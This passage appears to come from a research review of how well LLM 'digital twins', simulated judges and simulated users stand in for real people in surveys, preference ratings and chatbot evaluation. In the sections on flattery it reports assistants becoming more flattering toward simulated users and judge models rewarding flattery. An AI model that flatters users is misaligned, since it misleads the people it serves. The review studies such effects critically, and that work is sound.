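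Finally, the twins were hyper-rational, meaning that their answers showed more knowledge and better reasoning than people's. People are often more likely to choose a product when a third option makes it the middle one, but the twins did not show this compromise effect. Zhang and Ma report a similar failure with anchoring, the tendency for people's guesses to drift towards a number they have just seen. Asked how many African countries there are, one model ignored the number it was shown and gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. Models can also reproduce a bias described in their training data. The Columbia twins favoured a preselected option, as people usually do, in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Richer personas did not make Park and colleagues' simulations less rational in the economic games.

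### Using data that already exist

Few companies can interview their customers for two hours, but many have years of survey answers and purchase records. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, tested whether such data are good enough to simulate people. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984 and was not designed for this purpose. They gave three freely downloadable models 38 demographic facts and up to 728 other answers from each of 500 participants, then had the models predict 183 more answers per participant.

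Results improved unevenly as the persona grew. From demographics alone to the full set of answers, accuracy rose by 5.2 points and the correlation across people by about 0.22, averaged over all setups. The first 182 answers did not improve accuracy, most of the gain came from the next 364, and the last 182 added little to the correlation. Choosing the questions on which people differed most was no better than choosing at random.

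Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 0.788, and Qwen 3 had the best correlation, 0.590, which is three times the Columbia figure. Kinzinger and Hartmann ran one setup both with and without a persona. In that setup, the full set of answers improved accuracy by 10.8 points over no persona, compared with 1.4 points in the Columbia study.

Kinzinger and Hartmann conclude that existing data are enough to build useful twins, but they tested mostly factual questions. Only seven of the 183 concerned attitudes, values or personality. Far more were about migration, housing and employment, and because the researchers split the questions at random, the persona often contained answers on the same subjects as the test questions. Household informants also do well on lasting facts of this kind. Kinzinger and Hartmann acknowledge that the panel does not include the brand choices that market researchers usually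 study, so the result is weak evidence of how well twins predict preferences.

Their comparison of formats is still useful. They gave the models either the original questions and answers or a written summary about a third as long. With the full set of answers, every model was more accurate using the original format, by up to 9.8 points. The summaries lost detail. For example, one participant chose the lowest of six points for how annoyed she gets when others take attention away from her, but her summary stated only that she does not get annoyed. In the Columbia study, by contrast, a summary a tenth as long as the full persona worked about as well, possibly because it kept numbers, such as how a person's personality scores ranked among all participants.

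### Past judgments as a persona

A person's earlier choices between answers should be the most relevant information for predicting which of two answers they will prefer. *PERSONAJUDGE* tested this with 32 annotators, all of them professionals. They judged which of two chatbot answers was more helpful in one task and which was less harmful in the other. Each task had 700 conversations, and three annotators judged each conversation. Each task had 21 annotators, who made 100 judgments each, and ten annotators did both tasks.

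While the annotators worked, the software recorded their clicks, scrolling and pauses. Afterwards they watched a replay of their screen and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, compared the answers and reached a judgment.

The researchers set aside 40 of each annotator's judgments as possible examples and had the models predict the other 60. Annotators could answer "neutral", so the prediction had two steps:

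1. The model sees examples labelled "preference" or "no preference" and predicts whether the annotator has a preference on the new pair. If not, the prediction is "neutral".
2. If the model predicts a preference, it sees examples in which the annotator chose one of the answers, and it predicts which answer the annotator chose this time.

He and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of four models, four kinds of example, and one, two, four or eight examples per step. The table gives the average accuracy for each kind of example.

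| What the model saw | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and interface records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgments and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Judgments, interface records and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Past judgments alone helped a little. Reasons added 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness, presumably because they show which qualities an annotator cares about. The interface records take no extra effort to collect, but they made predictions worse, even when combined with reasons. Mouse movements have no obvious connection to what somebody values. A simpler measure, such as total reading time, might work better.

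Across all 64 combinations, examples added an average of 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. The best setup for harmlessness, which He and colleagues recommend for both tasks, was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons. It reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, gains of 9.9 and 5.8 points over the same model without examples. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the setup after seeing how all 64 did on the test judgments. The two steps use separate examples, so the setup can require up to 16 explained judgments, or about an hour and a half of the annotator's time. Going from four examples to eight helped little.

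The examples seem to have helped by giving the model information about the individual, rather than by showing it what the task looks like. When He and colleagues replaced each annotator's examples with other annotators' and changed nothing else, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness, on the judgments where they could make the comparison. Other people's examples therefore seem to have been no better than none.

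That information was limited, however, since the average setup did not reliably beat always guessing each annotator's most frequent label (roughly 50% on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness). In the fifth or so of judgments where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models predicted 36.7% correctly on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. He and colleagues point out that a prediction based on the majority would get all of these wrong. But chance is 33.3%, so the models did only slightly better than guessing at random.

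Annotators who often disagreed with the others were also harder to predict overall. For helpfulness judgments, the correlation between an annotator's rate of disagreement and the models' accuracy was −0.68. Judges built from past choices therefore tended to be least accurate for the people whose preferences are hardest to guess from everyone else's.

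## How often simulated judges agree with the people they represent

By 2024, researchers were using simulated judges to evaluate personalised chatbots, mostly without checking the judges against real people. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, ran the first systematic check. They gave a model a short profile of a real person and two options, then compared the model's pick with what that person had chosen or written. The model judged existing material and did not hold a conversation.

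### Four datasets, one of them about chatbot answers

The best of the four models is labeled GPT-4 in the results, but according to the appendix it was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The others were the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, and Llama 3 70B and Command R+, both from spring 2024. The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with the real people. Random guessing would score 50% on every dataset.

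| Dataset | What the model had to pick | With profile | Without profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | The text that the person wrote | 94.6% | – |
| PRISM | The chatbot answer that the person rated higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | The person's answer to a survey question with two options | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathetic Conversation | The reaction to a news article that the person wrote | 59.1% | 49.8% |

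(The paper attributes the comparison without profiles to Command R+, but the figures with profiles are exactly GPT-4o's, so this is probably a slip.)

The average with profiles is 72.5%, but it falls to 65.1% without Personal Reddit, a dataset that hardly tests preference. Its creators wanted to know whether models can work out facts about people from their posts, such as that someone who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school is probably in their late forties. In the test by Dong and colleagues, the profile listed facts of this kind, and often only one of the two texts fitted them, so a careful reader could choose correctly without knowing what the person likes.

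The task in Empathetic Conversation is also to identify who wrote a text. Its articles are meant to evoke sympathy, and most people react to them in much the same way, so it is hard to tell who wrote what. OpinionQA comes from Pew Research Center polls. PRISM is the only one of the four in which people compared chatbot answers, so it is the closest to what a simulated persona judge does.

For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models on a hidden scale from 1 to 100. Dong and colleagues used about 1,000 pairs of answers to people's opening messages. They left out pairs rated within ten points of each other, refusals, and answers written by the judging model, and they shuffled the order of the two answers. These precautions are sensible, but excluding pairs with close ratings means the 72.8% applies only to fairly clear preferences.

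GPT-4o scored 68.5% on PRISM when it knew nothing about the person and 72.8% when it had a profile. Chance is 50%, so 18.5 of the 22.8 points above chance came from recognising the answer that people generally prefer, and 4.3 came from the profile. The profile contained nine facts, such as age, country, education and religion. Dong and colleagues call this lack of relevant information persona sparsity, and give the example that knowing someone is a doctor is little help in predicting which drinks they like. Profiles helped slightly more on OpinionQA, where they included party and ideology and the questions were often political.

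### Keeping only the judgments the model is sure of

Some profiles may be too thin to support a prediction, so Dong and colleagues asked the models to rate their certainty in each choice from 1 to 100. They told the models to reserve the top of the scale for direct and explicit evidence in the profile, and the bottom for weak hints. They then split the judgments at a threshold of 80.

| GPT-4o on | Judgments above the threshold | Correct above it | Correct below it |
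|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 120 of 991 (12%) | about 90% | 70% |
| OpinionQA | 480 of 3,015 (16%) | 80% | 60% |
| Empathetic Conversation | 4 of 506 (1%) | 100% | 59% |
| Personal Reddit | 243 of 523 (46%) | 94% | 95% |

On the two larger datasets, the stated certainty was informative, unlike that of most of the dating partners and spouses in earlier sections. Stated certainty from other models was much less useful. GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on OpinionQA when it stated high certainty. Llama 3 gave high certainty to three quarters of its PRISM judgments and was right on 75% of those, so the filter removed only a quarter of its judgments and improved accuracy little. A certainty threshold that works for one model may not work for another.

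Even with GPT-4o, the filter leaves 871 of the 991 PRISM judgments unused. It may also select the wrong cases. When Dong and colleagues removed everything from the PRISM profiles except religion, GPT-4o still stated high certainty for 92 pairs and was right on 88% of them. The other eight facts had added only 28 confident judgments. As the researchers also suggest, one answer in these pairs was probably so much better that the profile hardly mattered. The instructions told the model to base its certainty on the profile, but its certainty seems to have depended on the answers as well.

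The filter worked as intended on OpinionQA. When the profile gave only a person's religion, the number of confident judgments fell from 480 to 10. Survey questions have no generally better answer, so the model had to rely on the profile.

A developer who tests a personalised chatbot using only the confident judgments on pairs like those in PRISM will be left mostly with pairs on which almost any two people would agree. This filter tends to discard the pairs that divide people, where personalisation matters most. The chatbot could therefore pass the test by writing answers that are good for everybody.

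Dong and colleagues also tried letting the models declare a tie. They rarely did, and on Empathetic Conversation GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 41.7%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. The researchers prefer the certainty scale because users can adjust the threshold afterwards.

### Strangers with the same profile

A poor score might mean that the model is bad at the task or that nobody could do it with so little information. To find out, Dong and colleagues recruited 30 Americans online and gave them the same instructions and profiles as the model. Three people judged each of 300 of the OpinionQA cases. Their majority answer was right in 190 cases (63.3%), and GPT-4o was right in 187 (62.3%).

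Single annotators did slightly worse, with 59.6% correct. A developer who would otherwise pay one stranger to guess what users want therefore loses no accuracy by using the model, at least on survey questions like these. Dong and colleagues add that the model did better than people when both were confident, but the difference could easily be chance, since the model got 38 of 48 correct and the human majority got 30 of 42.

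The comparison suggests that the thin profile limits both the people and the model. It doesn't show that either used the profile well, because the paper doesn't report how often guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right. Strangers are also a weak benchmark. Survey agencies and hospitals prefer household members and relatives as proxies because these people know things about the person that no list of demographic facts contains.

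### Ranking four chatbots for 497 people

PRISM-X, the study by Kirk and colleagues, put a simulated judge through a harder test on people from the same pool. In September 2025, almost two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned and compared four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- a generic version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from 2024
- the same model with further training on the ratings of all PRISM participants together
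- the same model with training that also adapted it to each participant's own ratings
- a Llama model whose instructions included facts about the participant or a summary of their preferences

Each participant completed four trials. In one they could talk about anything, and the other three were about their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each trial, they wrote an opening message, saw replies from four chatbots side by side and picked the best. They then talked to all four chatbots for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each one from 0 to 100. The researchers randomized the chatbots' positions on the screen.

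Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o the four conversations from a participant's trial and asked it to rank the chatbots as that participant would. The persona contained the participant's demographic facts, their description of how an AI should behave, and a statement of their values. The participants had written these texts in 2023, but the texts were probably not out of date, since 92% agreed two years later that their description of the ideal AI still reflected their preferences. After removing trials with technical errors, the researchers compared 1,855 simulated rankings with the real ones, from 497 people.

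They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that counts pairs. Four chatbots form six pairs, and for each pair the judge either has the participant's order or the reverse:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / 6

If a participant ranks the chatbots A, B, C, D and the judge predicts B, A, C, D, they order five of the six pairs the same way, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Random rankings give an average tau of 0. The ceiling comes from comparing each participant's ranking with their own ratings in the same trial.

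| Measure | Chance | GPT-4o | Ceiling | Rescaled from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 39% |
| Favourite identified | 25% | 40.1% | 68.8% | 34% |

A tau of 0.22 means the judge ordered about 3.7 of the six pairs correctly. Guessing would get three right, and the participants' own ratings would get about 4.7. For the favourite, the rescaled score is (40.1 − 25) / (68.8 − 25), or 34%. GPT-5.2 also reached 34% with the ChatGPT users' memories, but the two tasks and their ceilings are too different for the match to mean much.

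Chance is again an easy baseline to beat. Going by the odds that Kirk and colleagues report, the most popular chatbot was the favourite in about a third of trials, so someone who always named it would be right about 33% of the time. Measured from that baseline, the judge covers only about a fifth of the distance to the ceiling. As with the ChatGPT users, a developer would have to ask real people to find out which chatbot to name.

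In pairs, the PRISM-X tau of 0.22 amounts to 61% agreement, well below the 72.8% that Dong and colleagues found on PRISM with the same family of model. The persona in PRISM-X was richer, so a lack of information about the person can't explain the drop. It probably comes from the answers being compared. The original PRISM answers came from 21 models of very different quality, and Dong and colleagues had dropped the near-ties, while PRISM-X compared four versions of Llama and kept every pair, however close. A judge that mainly recognises good answers will do well only when quality varies widely, so an agreement rate from one set of answers is a poor guide to the rate on another.

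### An almost correct ranking of the chatbots

GPT-4o was much better at predicting which chatbots people like overall. Kirk and colleagues fitted one Plackett–Luce model to the human rankings and another to the simulated ones. This statistical model gives each option a worth, the probability that it ranks first. The two sets of worths correlated at 0.99.

That correlation covers only four points, so it can stay high even when the judge gets the order wrong. If the true worths are 30.5%, 29.5%, 22% and 18%, and a judge reproduces them exactly but swaps the first two, the correlation is still 0.99. GPT-4o made this mistake as the simulated judge, reversing the order of the top two chatbots. People put the individually trained chatbot slightly ahead of the one trained on everybody's ratings.

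Part of the success comes from averaging over 1,855 trials, which cancels out random errors about individuals and makes even a weak tendency to agree with people visible. The judge also shared some of the participants' general tastes, favouring longer conversations and more specific answers, and rewarding flattery about as much as they did.

A rule that preferred longer replies would have produced the human ranking, except for the order of the top two chatbots. The first replies averaged about 355 characters for the two trained chatbots, 306 for the generic one and 262 for the one with personal facts in its instructions. The 497 personas may therefore have had little effect on the simulated ranking, but Kirk and colleagues would have needed to run the judge without personas to find out.

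Swapping the top two chatbots was a small error in that the participants' own rankings did not clearly separate them and the ratings differed by only 1.5 points out of 100. But that comparison was one of the main reasons for the study, since it shows whether training on a person's own ratings adds anything to training on everyone's. A developer who relied on the simulation would have picked the wrong winner. A judge with ordinary tastes can easily detect large differences between systems, but the differences due to personalisation are usually small.

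### The pull of the first answer

Because the chatbots appeared in random order, the favourite should have been in each position in 25% of trials. Kirk and colleagues checked this for the participants and for two versions of the simulation, one that read the participants' conversations and one in which GPT-4o first held conversations of its own.

| Who ranked the chatbots | First position ranked best | Last position ranked best |
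|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o, reading participants' conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

People slightly favoured the last chatbot on the screen, while GPT-4o strongly favoured the first. When the model only had to read the conversations, the first chatbot won more than twice as often as the last. The prompt included an explicit instruction not to let the order influence the ranking. The two biases may differ because participants could look back and forth between four panels, while the model received the four conversations as one long text.

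Random order keeps this bias from favouring any particular chatbot, so the bias doesn't change the overall ranking, but random order doesn't make the individual predictions more accurate. When position decides the judge's choice, that choice doesn't depend on the person's taste, so it is right only as often as a random guess.

The problem persists in 2026 models, though its size is hard to compare. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, the judge is gpt-6-luna, which chooses between two answers at a time. It leaned towards the answer shown first by 0.24 to 0.48 in log-odds, which would turn an even choice into a roughly 56% to 62% chance of choosing the first answer. The researchers used four prompts for each comparison, varying the order of the answers and their labels. The judge favoured the same answer under all four prompts in only 54% to 55% of comparisons.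 Changing the labels made little difference, so the order seems to be the main cause. Averaging over both orders removes a constant lean towards the first answer, but a developer who asks only once will often get a result that would change if the order were reversed.

### Tests of newer models

GPT-4o is now two and a half years old and far behind the best models, but comparable tests of its successors are rare because they require real people to judge material that concerns them personally. The closest is the ChatGPT study, in which GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, matched users' clear preferences 58.1% of the time. This is lower than GPT-4o's 72.8% on PRISM, but it doesn't mean that judges have become worse, because both answers in each ChatGPT pair came from the same model and so differed less in quality.

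GPT-5.2 also favoured answers that used the stored facts far more often than the users did. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) suggests that this tendency is common among current models. The researchers paired facts about 47 real chatbot users with new questions. Three human annotators and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (both from early 2026), then judged whether each fact should affect the answer. The models marked 20% to 40% more facts as relevant than people did. The models also agreed strongly with one another, so a majority vote among them would not have revealed the error.

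The same happened with finished answers. Human annotators considered personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, whereas the model judges mostly rated the personalised ones higher. The annotators were not the users whose facts appeared in the answers, and those users might have valued the personal details more. But the ChatGPT users judged answers about themselves, and GPT-5.2 erred in the same direction. A company that used such a judge to decide whether to add personal details would probably add too many.

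Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, interviewed 293 homeowners about windows and doors for about half an hour each and built a digital twin of each one. The homeowners and their twins then judged the same mailers, commercials and advertising claims from a real manufacturer. Twins given the interview predicted their homeowner's responses better than twins given only demographics. Follow-up questions from an AI interviewer produced longer and deeper interviews than a fixed list of questions, but did not make the twins' predictions more accurate.

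Deng and colleagues also compared the reasons that participants and twins gave. Participants often reacted quickly and intuitively, especially to images and videos, while the twins produced long analyses of the material. A twin may therefore reflect its participant's concern about energy bills but fail to predict that a photograph put them off. Adding the participant's response to one similar item improved rating predictions, which fits He and colleagues' finding that past judgments help somewhat.

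Newer models seem to be getting better at predicting what a group thinks. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, GPT-5.5 reached a kappa of 0.59 with the majority vote of human annotators, up from 0.48 for GPT-5.4. The newer score is 82% of the agreement between experts. The improvement may not carry over to predicting individuals, because a majority vote leaves out how they differ.

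Some recent scores look like accuracy at predicting individuals but are less closely tied to real people. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that the best general model, Gemini 3 Flash from December 2025, scored below 76% in every domain, and it puts the attainable score close to 100%. Real people are far less consistent than that when they repeat their own choices, so the benchmark's labels are probably more regular than human preferences.

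Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, play the user in logged ChatGPT conversations and rate each reply. Its ratings correlated at 0.49 with the reference ratings, which the same model had produced by estimating from the logs how satisfied the user was. Users neither complained nor expressed praise in about 62% of these turns, so the logs often contained little evidence of their satisfaction. The correlation therefore measures agreement between two sets of ratings from the same model, and only indirectly measures agreement with the users.

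More capable models have not reliably been better stand-ins for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that more capable models were not consistently more faithful. It also found that simulated users gave more positive feedback than real ones. In the survey data that Ahn and colleagues analysed, twins running on GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, accounted for 4.44% of the variance in people's departures from the average answer. Twins running on four other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were both released later that year, accounted for 2.19% to 3.44%.

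Ahn and colleagues suggest that this is because the model misses most of what sets a person apart on particular questions. Someone might rate everything higher than most people do, or might differ by question, liking jazz more than most people but coriander less. The researchers separated these two kinds of difference using questions that participants in *Twin-2K-500* had answered twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variance in people's differences from the average was stable over that time. Of those 61 points, 55 were specific to the question, and the model recovered only about a tenth of this part. The participants' own earlier answers recovered 58%, so people's inconsistency can't be the main reason for the model's failure.

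The personas contained some of the missing information. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the same records together with other participants' answers to each question. In the data from Peng and colleagues, it accounted for 9.0% of the variance, about twice as much as GPT-4.1. The training gave it an advantage, because GPT-4.1 was not given data on how other people's records related to their answers.

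The language model's success also depended on the subject. In *Twin-2K-500*, the question-specific preferences it recovered made up 13.4% of the variance on ten questions about policy support, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions. A persona's political facts are a fairly good guide to the person's view of a policy, but few personas contain anything comparable about how the person likes a question answered.

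## When the simulated user also holds the conversation

The judges in the previous section read existing material. A new chatbot has no conversations to read until people have used it, so a simulated user often has to talk to the chatbot before judging it.

Errors can now build on one another. Suppose a real user would have typed "cant sleep again, boss wants me in sat". The simulated user has that person's persona but opens with a polished question about work-life balance. The assistant answers that question with general advice on setting boundaries. The simulated user thanks it warmly and asks for more tips, which the assistant provides. Even if the simulated user could judge this person's taste perfectly, it would be rating replies that the person would never have seen.

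### Half the accuracy

Kirk and colleagues tested how much this reduces accuracy. In the comparison described earlier, GPT-4o read the participants' conversations before ranking the four chatbots. In a second version, GPT-4o received only the persona and the instruction given to the participant, such as to discuss something controversial. It then held its own conversations with all four chatbots before ranking them.

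| Measure | Chance | After its own conversations | After reading the participant's | Participant's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Favourite identified | 25% | 32.3% | 40.1% | 68.8% |

A tau of 0.11 means that GPT-4o ordered about 3.3 of the six pairs of chatbots correctly, when guessing would get three. Always naming the most popular chatbot would have identified the favourite about as often as GPT-4o did.

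The conversations may not explain the whole drop, because GPT-4o was also more biased towards the first chatbot in this version. The ceiling is too high for this task because it compares two judgments of the same conversations, and participants might themselves have ranked the chatbots differently after new conversations.

When Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o the participant's real opening message and let it continue from there, the results were similar, so choosing the wrong topic doesn't seem to be the main problem. Something must also go wrong later in the conversation or in the judgment.

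The overall ranking of the four chatbots still agreed with the human results, and their estimated popularity correlated with those results at 0.98. This time GPT-4o also put the top two in the right order, though they were close enough that this could be luck.

### Topics and style

Simulated users tended to raise safe, familiar subjects, such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. They also discussed events after GPT-4o's training data ended, such as the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. A chatbot that handles these subjects badly could therefore still do well with simulated users.

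The simulated users also resembled one another more than real people did. Kirk and colleagues converted users' messages into numbers representing their meaning, then measured the distance between every pair of users given the same instruction. In every domain, there was a cutoff distance for which the share of pairs closer than the cutoff was more than 90 percentage points higher among simulated users than among real people. The difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, the subject on which real people's conversations varied most. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that reading simulated conversations one at a time would not reveal this problem, because each may look realistic by itself.

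An automated grader scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. Flattery includes excessive praise and unwarranted agreement.

| Trait of the user's messages | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Self-disclosure | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating the persona word for word | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |

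The largest gap was in naturalness. People wrote short, informal messages with mistakes, while GPT-4o wrote long, polished ones. Self-disclosure may matter more for testing personalisation, because a simulated user who recites their values and preferences gives the assistant information that a real person would often leave out. This makes adapting to the user look easier than it is.

The assistants also behaved differently with simulated users. Their replies scored 0.41 points higher on flattery, 0.85 higher on specificity and 1.25 higher on willingness to take a position. Specificity was the trait that best predicted how highly participants rated a chatbot. A developer could therefore see better answers in the simulation than real users will get.

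### How flattery spreads between user and assistant

Kirk and colleagues also examined how the two sides influence each other in conversations with at least three user messages. They predicted how flattering each message would be from how flattering the other side had just been, holding constant the flattery in the writer's own previous message. A positive number means that more flattery from one side tends to precede more from the other.

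| Direction | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| From assistant to user | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| From user to assistant | 0.151 | −0.084 |

In conversations with real people, a flattering reply from the assistant made the user slightly more flattering, which made the assistant more flattering in turn. Simulated users reacted to a flattering assistant in the same way, but when they became more flattering, the assistant became less so.

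This is consistent with the higher average flattery in simulated conversations, because the average measures the level of flattery and these numbers measure how it changes from turn to turn. A developer who used simulated users to check whether a chatbot drifts into flattery would overestimate how flattering it usually is and miss the mutual escalation.

Friendliness followed a similar pattern. In conversations with real users, the user and the assistant each became more personal when the other did. Simulated users were very friendly from the start and hardly responded to the assistant's tone, while the assistant gradually became less friendly.

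The numbers are small, and they show the order of the changes but not the cause. Real users rarely flattered the assistant, so the human result depends on relatively few messages. But the numbers show that a simulation could match real users' average level of flattery and still get the course of a conversation wrong.

### Whether the assistant completes the task

Simulated users also test customer service assistants, whose success is easier to define. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used retail tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test in which a customer asks an AI assistant for something like exchanging a keyboard or cancelling an order. The assistant succeeds if it makes exactly the right changes to the shop's database and gives the customer all the required information. This measures whether the assistant completed the task, not whether the customer liked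 its answers or preferred it to another assistant.

The researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant. They chose 18 tasks, three at each success rate from zero to five out of five, so average success with simulated customers was 50%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four tasks, with GPT-4o still as the assistant.

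With the American participants, the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time. That is close to 50%, but errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five with simulated customers, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues summarised these gaps as a calibration error of 15.1 points, the average absolute difference between the two success rates across the six difficulty levels.

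Part of this error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task that failed five times in a row probably did so partly by chance, so it would tend to succeed more often in new attempts even with the same simulated customer. When the researchers reran the simulation with a less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. But the effect of task selection applies to all groups of participants, so it doesn't explain why the simulation represented some groups worse than others.

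| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

Simulated customers were the poorest stand-ins for Indian participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. Across all ages, the calibration error was 20.3 for AAVE speakers and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The assistant also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6%. This gap in success rates was widest among people aged 55 or over, at 33.4% and 52.1%, though that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. All the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were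 White, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the two groups.

Telling the model whom to represent did not reliably reduce the calibration error. When the researchers gave simulated customers a typical name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, the error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria.

The simulation also gave a misleading picture of why tasks failed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of the real conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Real customers misunderstood things or followed only part of their instructions. A company that relied on the simulation might work on how the assistant handles clear requests when it should work on how it helps confused customers.

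*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* shows with the same benchmark that success rates can't replace customers' opinions. People who played the customer considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Their overall ratings were almost the same whether the conversation passed or failed.

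### Customers who lose interest

Participants in both customer service studies acted out a goal that researchers had given them, so unlike real customers, they couldn't decide that they no longer wanted the keyboard. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment.

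Chen gave a model the real conversation up to a certain point and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying. For customers who eventually paid, the real and simulated classifications matched closely. For those who did not, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. The customer seemed to be considering the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. Real customers said they were busy and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price.

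Earlier mistakes by the simulated customer can't explain this, because every message followed a real conversation. In a full simulation, the sales agent would answer the question about the price, and the conversation would move further from one the real customer would have had. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers, so a simulation would make pushy selling look more effective than it is.

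Chen then told the model that the customer could be uninterested or impatient. This reduced the average error to about a fifth, but mostly by making eventual buyers seem less interested than they were. The instruction made the model simulate boredom, but not specifically for the customers who were losing interest.

### Simulators trained on real users

Most of these simulations used chat models, whose training to be helpful and polite may be part of the problem. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models without that training predict users' messages much more accurately and preserve more of the variety among them. Several groups now train models on what real users wrote.

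UserLM-8b learned to write the user's side of real ChatGPT conversations. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe the probable beliefs, goals, emotions, values, stance and communication style behind a user's words. During training, another model compares these descriptions with what the user actually wrote and rewards the ones that fit.

HumanLM's responses matched those of real users 16.3% better than the best alternative's, averaged over six kinds of text. On conversations with chatbots, the improvement was only 4.3%. Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to respond to a Reddit post and compare their response with three simulated ones. HumanLM's was the most similar in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for two other versions of the same base model. This is evidence that HumanLM can predict a person's reaction to a post, but the study with these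 participants didn't include any conversations.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares whole conversations. The researchers had a model describe how each user behaved, sorted the descriptions into 500 types, and measured how much the mix of types differed between simulated and real users. A score of 0 would mean no difference.

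| Users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |

The trained simulators roughly matched much larger models, but all of them were far from real users. UserLM-8b was the closest on writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations, which gave it an advantage.

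In customer service, the trained simulators did worse than ordinary chat models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* combines users' behaviour, task success and ratings into a score out of 100. Real people scored 92.7, the best chat model 76.0, UserLM-8b 62.0 and HumanLM 46.9. This version of HumanLM was trained on Reddit discussions of personal problems, which are poor preparation for customer service conversations. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

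The best evidence that training the simulator helps comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained copies of a small assistant in conversations with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better reply each time. The assistant trained with an ordinary chat model playing the user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so the training made no noticeable difference to people. The assistant trained with a simulator that had itself been trained on real users' messages won 58.1%.

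Using a larger chat model to play the user did not produce a significantly better assistant in automated tests, but using a larger trained simulator did. *MIMESIS* (2026) also reports that a trained simulator produced better assistants than GPT-5.5 did, but it tested them with nine other simulated users, not people.

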